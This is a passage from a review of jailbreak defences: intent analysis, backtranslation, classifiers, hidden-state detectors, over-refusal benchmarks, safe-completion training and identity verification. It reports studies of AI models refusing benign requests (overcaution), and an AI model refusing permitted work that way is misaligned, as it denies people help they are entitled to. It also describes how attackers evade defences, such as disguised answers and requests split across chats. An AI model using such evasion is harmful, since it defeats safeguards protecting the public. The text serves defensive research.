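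The table gives PAIR's success rates on 100 harmful requests. PAIR ran against each defended model, with up to 45 attempts per request, so these figures reflect an adaptive attacker.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Prompted to state the intent | Trained to state the intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 97% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 74% | 60% | 40% |

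Prompting cut the success rate to zero in all three models when the attack was a fixed template that nests the request in fiction. It was less effective against attackers who could keep trying. The trained models were more resistant, although an attack that combines a hand-written template with an optimised suffix still succeeded against Qwen 49% of the time.

The success rates count only answers that a judge model scored 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. GPT-4.1 mini's average score after training was 6.5, so its answers to the 60 requests that PAIR "failed" on must have averaged about 4.2. Some of those answers probably gave partial help.

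Yeo and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests without stating their intent. It didn't stop PAIR, which still succeeded against Llama 98% of the time. But that training used plain harmful requests, while Intent-FT used disguised ones, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the improvement came from stating the intent or just from seeing disguised requests during training. A fairer control would be a model trained to refuse the same disguised requests without stating their intent.

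Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the statement matters. They again sent PAIR prompts that had jailbroken the original models, this time with an intent statement written by one of the trained models. Without any new training, GPT-4.1 mini now resisted nearly all of them, and Llama resisted many more than before. The statements made much less difference in Qwen, so stating the goal evidently isn't enough for a model with a weak tendency to refuse.

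Training a model to state the intent can also help people who ask innocently. On the harmless XSTest questions, training made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse less often than they had with no defence, whereas prompting for the intent made refusals more common. When one question asked how to "smash" an exam, the trained model took this to mean doing well, but a model prompted for the intent suspected cheating. Yeo and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to excessive caution, encouraged by safety reminders in both stages of the intent-analysis prompt.

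### Working backwards from the answer

Everything in a request is under the attacker's control. He has less control over the answer, which must contain something useful to him. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the answer to recover the question:

1. The model writes a draft answer, which the user doesn't see. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal.
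2. Otherwise, another language model reads the draft, without the request, and guesses what request it answers. If several are possible, it gives the most harmful.
3. The original model responds to the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. If it doesn't, the user gets the draft.

Suppose the assistant drafts a correction saying that the lawyer forged the will, not the gardener. A model that hasn't seen the newsletter or been told about the proofreading could well guess from the draft that somebody asked who forged the will. The assistant refuses that question, so the draft never reaches the member. This works even if the assistant missed the problem when it read the summary. Chua and colleagues likewise found that the harm signal for reworded requests appeared in Llama only during the answer.

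The method is less certain to work if the draft is a whole corrected summary with the lawyer's name halfway through. The guessing model will then most likely guess that somebody asked for a plot summary, which the assistant might not refuse. The instruction to give the most harmful possibility should help, but only if the guessing model has information about what the club considers harmful.

A bad guess can also cause an unnecessary refusal. To reduce this, Wang, Bai and colleagues check how well the guess S′ explains the draft, using the average log-probability of the draft's first N tokens:

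fit = (1/N) × Σ log P(token i of the draft | S′ and the draft's earlier tokens)

The defence ignores its guess about what is being asked if the fit is below −2, a typical probability of about 14% per token. On the open model Vicuna 13B, this check improved answers to ordinary prompts without letting more attacks through.

The next table gives attack success rates on GPT-3.5, based on 50 harmful requests. In the middle column, the model rated how harmful its own draft was, and the system refused if the rating was too high.

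| Attack | No defence | Model rates its draft | Backtranslation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion prompts | 92% | 70% | 30% |
| PAIR, unaware of the defence | 64% | 34% | 12% |
| PAIR, adapting to the defence | 64% | 54% | 24% |

The result for persuasion prompts is the most relevant to innocent framings, although the attackers hadn't adapted those prompts to the defence. Both defences worked from the same draft, but their results differed greatly. One possible reason is that the model rating its own draft also saw the original request, and the framing could make the draft look acceptable. The backtranslation model never saw the framing. Wang, Bai and colleagues emphasise another possible reason. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and rating the harm in a text is a different task that the model may do badly.

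The protection backtranslation gives depends on the underlying model. An adaptive version of the PAIR attack succeeded 6% of the time on Llama 2 13B but 44% of the time on Vicuna, whose developers did little safety training. Backtranslation can't help if the model is willing to answer the plain question. It also roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time on a set of harmless questions, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the response to the guessed request after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds.

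### Screening answers with a classifier

A safeguard classifier can read the draft and block it without reconstructing a question. Yeo and colleagues tried two widely available classifiers on Llama. They applied OpenAI's moderation tool separately to requests and answers, and gave Llama Guard 3 the request and answer together. The PAIR attack still succeeded more than half the time with either classifier. OpenAI's tool also greatly increased refusals of harmless XSTest questions.

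If a classifier sees the request along with the answer, the innocent story can mislead it, just as it can mislead a model rating its own draft. Withholding the request removes the story, but also the context needed to judge the answer. An explanation of how a lock works may be fine for a locksmithing student but less so for someone who has just mentioned his neighbour's holiday, and the classifier can only tell these cases apart by using context that an attacker would falsify.

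Companies that screen answers must also choose when to do it. Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so a classifier that waits for the end would be too late unless the company holds the text back. A classifier that checks the text as it is written can stop the answer partway, but the user may already have seen the part he wanted, which can be as short as the lawyer's name in a corrected summary.

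Companies that run large closed models can build classifiers for their own rules, and these may be much better. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 screen both requests and answers, but the company's published result covers only one known technique. It therefore can't show how much screening answers would add against new innocent wording.

### Separating goal from framing inside the model

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate a request's goal from its framing in the model's hidden states. They begin with a simple theory of why framing works. The goal determines the rewards and penalties of complying, and the framing determines how much weight each gets:

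support for complying = Σ weight set by the framing × (reward − penalty) set by the goal

The model complies if the weighted total of a request's helpfulness and harm scores is above some threshold. In an invented example, a request scores +4 for helpfulness and −6 for harm, and the threshold is 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If a responsible-sounding purpose raises the weight on helpfulness to 1.5 and lowers the weight on harm to 0.5, the total is 6 − 3 = 3 and the model complies, even though the goal hasn't changed. This roughly describes refusal suppression, but it leaves out the possibility that the model misreads the goal.

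To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, Farzam and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that shared one and differed in the other. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, sometimes changing only the goal and sometimes only the framing. For example, the film club prompt could keep the newsletter story but ask about the film's running time, or keep the question about the forger but put it in a quiz. Including the plain versions of each goal, the researchers had 6,269 prompts, which they combined into 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

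They then trained a small network to turn a hidden state into two shorter vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing, while leaving the language model unchanged. The main part of the training loss is:

loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrastive loss falls when prompts with the same goal have similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals don't. It treats framing vectors the same way. The overlap is the average squared dot product of a prompt's goal and framing vectors. The reconstruction error measures how much of the original hidden state is lost, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

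The separation between goal and framing is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, differences in goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vectors, and framing accounted for 18%. In the framing vectors, framing accounted for 22% and goal for 18%, so these vectors carry nearly as much information about the goal as about the framing.

Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how framing normally varies. It uses this to rescale a new prompt's vector, removes the main directions in which harmless framings vary, and measures the squared length of what remains. It flags the prompt if the result is above the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts. By design, it should therefore flag about 5% of harmless prompts similar to those it learned from.

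The better of the detector's two versions, which looks for the layer where harmless and harmful framings differ most, was 74% to 94% accurate across eight open models. An earlier detector that also reads hidden states was 59% to 75% accurate. The test prompts came from the collection that GPT-4.1 helped write, so accuracy on prompts that people actually type could differ.

FrameShield separates out the goal of a request but doesn't use it. It checks for an odd presentation, whereas Latent Guard checks for a signal of harm. That could work well on an elaborate story about a dying novelist. It is less promising for the summary check, because people often ask chatbots to proofread things, and FrameShield might flag a real novelist with an odd request instead.

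### Two other ways of finding the disguise

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model reduce the request to a structured outline and then rebuild it from the outline alone. If the rebuilt request has lost something important, the system treats this as a sign that the original was hiding it. A second check looks for harmful meaning in the original request, and the system blocks any request that fails either check. On Qwen 2.5 72B, DoubtProbe cut the average success rate over nine sets of attacks from 23.7% to 3.3%.

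It did much worse on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which still succeeded 24.9% of the time, down from 42.8%. Yin and colleagues explain that such prompts read coherently, so little goes missing when the system rebuilds them. An innocent question should lose even less. Their results for PAIR, whose prompts are also fluently worded, fit this explanation. PAIR's prompts succeeded 34.2% of the time against the rebuilding check alone, and 4.9% of the time against the check on meaning, whether or not the rebuilding check was also used. The rebuilding check, which is the new part of DoubtProbe, therefore added nothing against fluent rewording.

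Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, store short descriptions of the techniques in known jailbreaks, such as assigning the model an amoral personality. When a request arrives, a language model describes the request's technique in the same way, looks up the five most similar entries, and uses them as examples to judge the request. The researchers altered jailbreaks with eight further methods, and 5.71% of these got through, compared with 25.41% when a model was prompted to analyse the intent. The system wrongly blocked 2.18% of harmless requests, while intent analysis blocked 34.89%. The researchers had written some of the harmless requests to look like jailbreaks, which may be why intent analysis blocked so many.

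Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a technique that isn't in its database. It also needs a capable model to write the descriptions, and when Llama 3.1 8B wrote them, 25.93% of attacks got through. Most of the eight attack methods tested used ciphers, code, translation or nested stories, so the test included little that resembles an innocent question. The descriptions deliberately omit what the attacker wants, so "asks for a text to be corrected" would fit both the summary check and thousands of honest requests.

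### When the framing fools the analysis too

A system that infers the goal of a request reads the same innocent framing as the model it protects, so it may be misled by it too. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to intent-analysis prompts. It reports that these prompts generally did about as well as its own defence, or slightly better, but did badly against complex jailbreaks such as those from AutoDAN. Instructions inside a jailbreak can override the instruction to analyse it.

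The analysis is meant to identify what the user wants, and an ignorance-style prompt supplies a believable answer, so it doesn't have to override anything. In the avoidance question, the man even gives that answer explicitly when he says he doesn't want to ruin the film for anybody.

The best reply is to analyse something that the framing influences less. Backtranslation does this by showing the guessing model only the draft. Training helps by giving the model practice at looking past the story. Neither fully solves the problem. An attacker who knows about backtranslation can ask for an answer whose purpose is hard to guess, perhaps a crossword that includes the forger's name. PAIR's success rate against backtranslation on Vicuna was 6% when the attack wasn't adapted to the defence and 44% when it was, which suggests that answers can be disguised too, though with more difficulty.

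### When there is no single true intent

Each training example for Intent-FT has a correct answer because somebody started with a harmful request and disguised it, but real requests often have no correct answer. The man introducing Friday's film may want to prepare his talk and also be curious about the ending. As in the Fable 5 case, an owner and a thief can ask for a repair in the same words, so even a skilled reader could not tell from the text which one is asking.

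A system can consider what the answer would do for anyone likely to send the request, instead of trying to work out the true intent. Backtranslation partly does this by choosing the most harmful request that fits the draft, but it ignores how unlikely the harmful reading may be. Often an answer can help an honest sender while being of little use to a harmful one. The assistant can tell the man to stop at the reading of the will. In the hacking novel example, the model trained with Intent-FT declined to give the method but offered general advice on writing such a scene.

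This reply fails when the useful part of the answer is also the dangerous part. For example, a working repair to a program shows where the flaw was, and a vaguer one wouldn't fix it. The developer then has to decide how much risk from dishonest users to accept in order to help honest ones, because inferring intent can't settle that question.

### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

A member who wants to know the forger's name could also ask for it in pieces. In separate messages, he asks which characters had access to the will, then whether the widow turns out to be innocent, and later about the nephew and the gardener. The answers rule out one person after another until only the lawyer is left, but a system that guessed at the request behind any single message would arrive at a fairly trivial question.

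The tests of intent analysis, backtranslation, FrameShield and DoubtProbe described here all assess the response to a single message, so they provide no evidence about this kind of request. People do spread attacks over a conversation, as the students in Rome did.

The natural remedy is to apply the same methods to the whole conversation. Someone who read all the assistant's answers together could easily guess that the member was trying to identify the forger. A backtranslation model could also read them together, though it would need more computing with every new message. Models can often recognise an attack from a whole conversation, but GPT-5 missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks from Rome.

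The remedy also assumes that the system can see all the questions together. The member could ask about the widow today and the nephew in a new chat tomorrow, have a friend ask about the gardener, or put some of the questions to another company's chatbot. A company could link chats from the same account, though all its users would lose some privacy, and it still couldn't see questions asked elsewhere.

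## What do these defences cost people who ask innocently?

A defence that stops disguised requests will also stop some honest ones, because honest people sometimes use the same words. How often depends heavily on the subject. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that six widely used models refused fewer than 3% of the harmless questions in XSTest, but between 15% and 45% of those in a harder collection.

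Developers can reduce the burden on innocent users by judging the answer instead of the request, or by checking who the user is. Neither method helps much when a beginner needs the risky detail and can't prove who they are.

### The same words from different people

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether it is safe to tell someone which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Everyday questions have the same problem. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs ordinary queries with different motives, such as a camper asking how to light a fire without matches, which an arsonist could also ask.

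If a chatbot has only the text to go on, then for any given text:

chance of refusal for an honest sender = chance of refusal for a dishonest sender

A more capable model may better estimate what share of the people who send a message mean harm, but it still has to treat them all alike. Intent analysis and backtranslation have the same limit, because the model produces the statement of intent or the draft answer from that same message.

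Honest users can explain why they are asking, but a pretender can give the same explanation, and explaining may even make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused people doing legitimate security work more often when they said they had authorisation. It attributes this to models treating such statements as a sign of a jailbreak. People may also be more likely to justify themselves when a request is risky, which would produce the same pattern unless the comparison holds the task fixed. If the paper's explanation is right, ignorance-style prompts indirectly harm honest users by making models more likely to refuse them when they truthfully explain themselves.

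The argument applies only to requests that an attacker and an honest person would word the same way. Many attackers ask for something an honest person wouldn't need, and a filter can catch those requests.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter flags 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged requests are malicious, or about 1.9%. In general:

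malicious share of flagged requests = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all requests that are malicious, c is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. The result depends strongly on p:

| Malicious requests | Malicious share of flagged requests | Harmless requests flagged for each malicious one caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
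| 1 in 10 | 67.9% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 16.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 526 |

If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, catching every malicious request would raise the share of flagged requests that are malicious only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share from 1.9% to 16.0%. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is realistic, since Wybitul cites about that figure for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Even then, a filter would flag about five harmless requests for each malicious one it caught.

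A flagged request in the first example is still about 19 times as likely to be malicious as an average one, which is a good reason to look at it again or answer it more carefully. But the user is almost certainly innocent, so the flag is a poor reason to ban them.

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whose harmless requests are flagged. If 5% of harmless requests came from security testers and biologists, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate could be flagging all of their requests and no one else's. The 95% catch rate doesn't apply to well-disguised requests, because if a malicious request has the same wording as a harmless one, the filter flags both or neither.

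### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal tests use questions that are harmless but look risky. The best-known test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, as in killing a Python process (stopping a program). Others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful ones, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example from "a Python process" to "a person".

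The annotators sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes refusing and then answering anyway. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, which Meta later dropped partly in response to these findings, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to particular words. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues later found that models refuse some requests that they represent internally as harmless.

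XSTest no longer separates leading models very well. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models 7,664 questions from public benchmarks, once each. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one. The table gives the results for three sets of harmless questions. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder than XSTest.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
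| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The low XSTest figures are weak evidence that developers have solved over-refusal, because the questions have been public since 2023 and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. The high figures on the harder sets don't show how often models refuse in ordinary use, because the designers of those sets looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, and not everyone would agree that all of them are harmless. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of the requests in the company's own set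 of benign requests.

The two rows for Opus 5 show how much the over-refusal rate depends on what a test counts. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and it did write refusals least often of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard. But a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of those questions. Counting these blocks gives Opus 5 the third-highest rate, even when the other models' figures include the few blocks that Jordan recorded for them. The user gets no answer either way, but the developer needs to know which component refused, because retraining the model won't make the classifier block fewer questions.

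Over-refusal can be far worse in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 55 of 60 trials with the standard wording. Mistral Large 3 refused one of 180 trials across all levels of risk, and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The 60 trials cover only 12 prompts, so the exact rate is unreliable, but the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused requests containing words like "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones.

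### The same task with three motives

XSTest's questions are clearly safe once the reader understands them, so they can't test how a model handles real ambiguity. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 115 sets of prompts, each based on one task. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that could serve either purpose, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. For the film club, the benign version might ask about the last scene for a member who has already seen the film, the malicious version for somebody who wants to spoil it for others, and the dual-use version without giving a reason.

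GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that only the motive changed within each set, and four people reviewed the results. For each answer:

utility = safety × helpfulness

Safety is scored 0 or 1, and helpfulness from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer therefore has zero utility however helpful it is, and a safe refusal has little. On dual-use prompts, the 20 models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.63. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one, so unsafe answers caused most of the loss on dual-use prompts and excessive caution caused little. Sonnet 4.6 was both the grader and one of the models tested, which could have biased the comparison between models.

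This benchmark varies the user's motive by changing the wording of the request, so it rewards a model for giving fuller help to someone who sounds benign. This is a weakness for ignorance-style prompts, because someone feigning innocence would write the benign version. To test how well a model handles identical requests from honest and dishonest people, a benchmark would have to score the same answer on how much it helps the honest sender and how much harm the dishonest one could do with it.

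### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training comes close to this. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe its use for GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

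Safe-completion training has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples to consult OpenAI's written policy and choose a type of response. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative.
2. The model practises on further prompts, and training reinforces the answers that earn a high reward.

The reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

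Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal.

Suppose the film club used this method on the avoidance question, with invented scores. Naming the lawyer is fully helpful but breaks the rule, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Advising the man to stop at the reading of the will might score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The assistant learns to give that advice without having to decide whether he is really introducing the film.

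Intent still matters in one case, when a user openly states a harmful aim. OpenAI's policy is then to refuse even general information that the model would give to others. This has almost no effect on honest people, but a careful attacker will avoid the refusal by not stating his aim.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and slightly more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on these prompts, but the models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole gain.

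On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the experimental model trained on safe completions was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Among the production models' answers that were graded unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The helpfulness averages include only answers that the grader judged safe, so they leave out help that some professionals lose under the new method. If o3 gave an honest fireworks engineer the full calculation he needed, for example, the grader would probably mark the answer unsafe, and it wouldn't count towards o3's average. A separate test with human reviewers only partly addresses this problem, because the reviewers weren't the people who had needed the answers. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing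 OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other experimental model's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

Uppaal and colleagues raise a different objection, that a general answer can still be unsafe. In their tests, high-level answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Answers were much safer when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task. They also found that small changes in wording could change a model's answer from safe to unsafe, the same brittleness that Yuan and colleagues criticised in refusal training.

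The advice to stop at the reading of the will is a concrete answer to a safer task. A vague answer might tell the man that the plot depends on a betrayal by someone the family trusted, which would reveal most of the secret without naming anyone.

### Checking who is asking

When an honest user and a dishonest one send the same prompt, a developer needs information from outside the text to tell them apart. *Structured access* (2022) was an early proposal to control who uses a system as well as what it can do. For example, a developer that didn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing medical text from the training data.

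Wybitul proposes a verification scheme for dual-use requests. A classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, and the user needs the matching credential to see it. An identity check might be enough for moderately risky biology, while the riskiest categories would require a biosafety certificate. He argues that the scheme can help honest users and won't hurt them if developers ask for verification only where they would otherwise refuse, because anyone who declines is no worse off than before. That is true as long as developers don't start refusing unverified users more often, which they might do once professionals can get answers by verifying.

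Cybersecurity companies and researchers can now apply to several such programmes. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out its principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI added higher tiers in April for people willing to prove that they defend systems. Individuals have to show government identification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Without one, their accounts return to the standard level of access.

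Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anyone can use the company's general models to review code or repair known flaws, but its classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works. Approved users face fewer of these blocks. Applicants describe their work and agree to security controls, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for the highest tier.

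These programmes help professionals whose work keeps setting off a classifier, and they make it harder for an attacker to get the same answers by pretending to be one. They verify identity and occupation, but a verified person can still misuse an answer or lose control of an account. The passkey requirement addresses stolen accounts. To detect misuse, Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, which is a drawback for people with confidential work.

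The programmes also exclude many honest people:

- Individuals can get only the lowest of Anthropic's tiers, and they need a paid plan.
- Anthropic may turn down organisations that it can't verify, or whose governments might force them to hand over access.
- It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.
- Researchers in some countries can't get the certificates that a scheme like Wybitul's would require.
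- Some people don't want a company to link their legal identity to their questions.

Verification works especially badly for real beginners, the people whom ignorance-style prompts imitate. It can confirm that someone is an expert, but not that someone's ignorance is honest. A beginner has no employer in the field, no certificate and no record of past work, and may have only one question.

A developer can also use information about users to be stricter with some of them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Other users don't face these extra refusals, but how fair this is depends on how accurate the flags are. If they came from a single filter like the one in the example, about 98% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

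### How strict should a developer be?

For a request that honest and dishonest people word identically, a developer has to weigh the harm of answering all of them against the harm of refusing all of them. Refusing does more good than answering if:

m × H > (1 − m) × B

Here m is the share of senders who are malicious, H is the extra harm a malicious sender could do with the answer, and B is the benefit an honest sender would lose without it. For the flagged requests in the earlier example, m is about 1.9%, so refusal is worthwhile only if H is more than about 53 times B.

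Severe harm can easily pass that test. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The damage from an attack on a hospital network or a power grid could outweigh the inconvenience to a very large number of programmers, even if almost nobody who sent the request meant harm. Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5.1, keeping a wide safety margin like Fable 5's and accepting that its classifiers would block some benign work.

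The case for answering is strongest when the information is easy to find. H counts only the extra harm that the answer makes possible, so it is close to zero if the attacker could find the same thing with a web search. Refusing then prevents almost no harm, even if most senders are malicious, and honest users still lose B. *Defensive Refusal Bias* adds that refusals slow down defenders but not attackers who use other tools, a point Moussouris also made about Fable 5.

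Developers don't know m or H precisely for most requests. The formula also allows for only two responses, refusing and answering in full. If a safe alternative meets most of an honest person's need, withholding the rest does them little harm, and the developer can justify being strict at a much lower level of risk.
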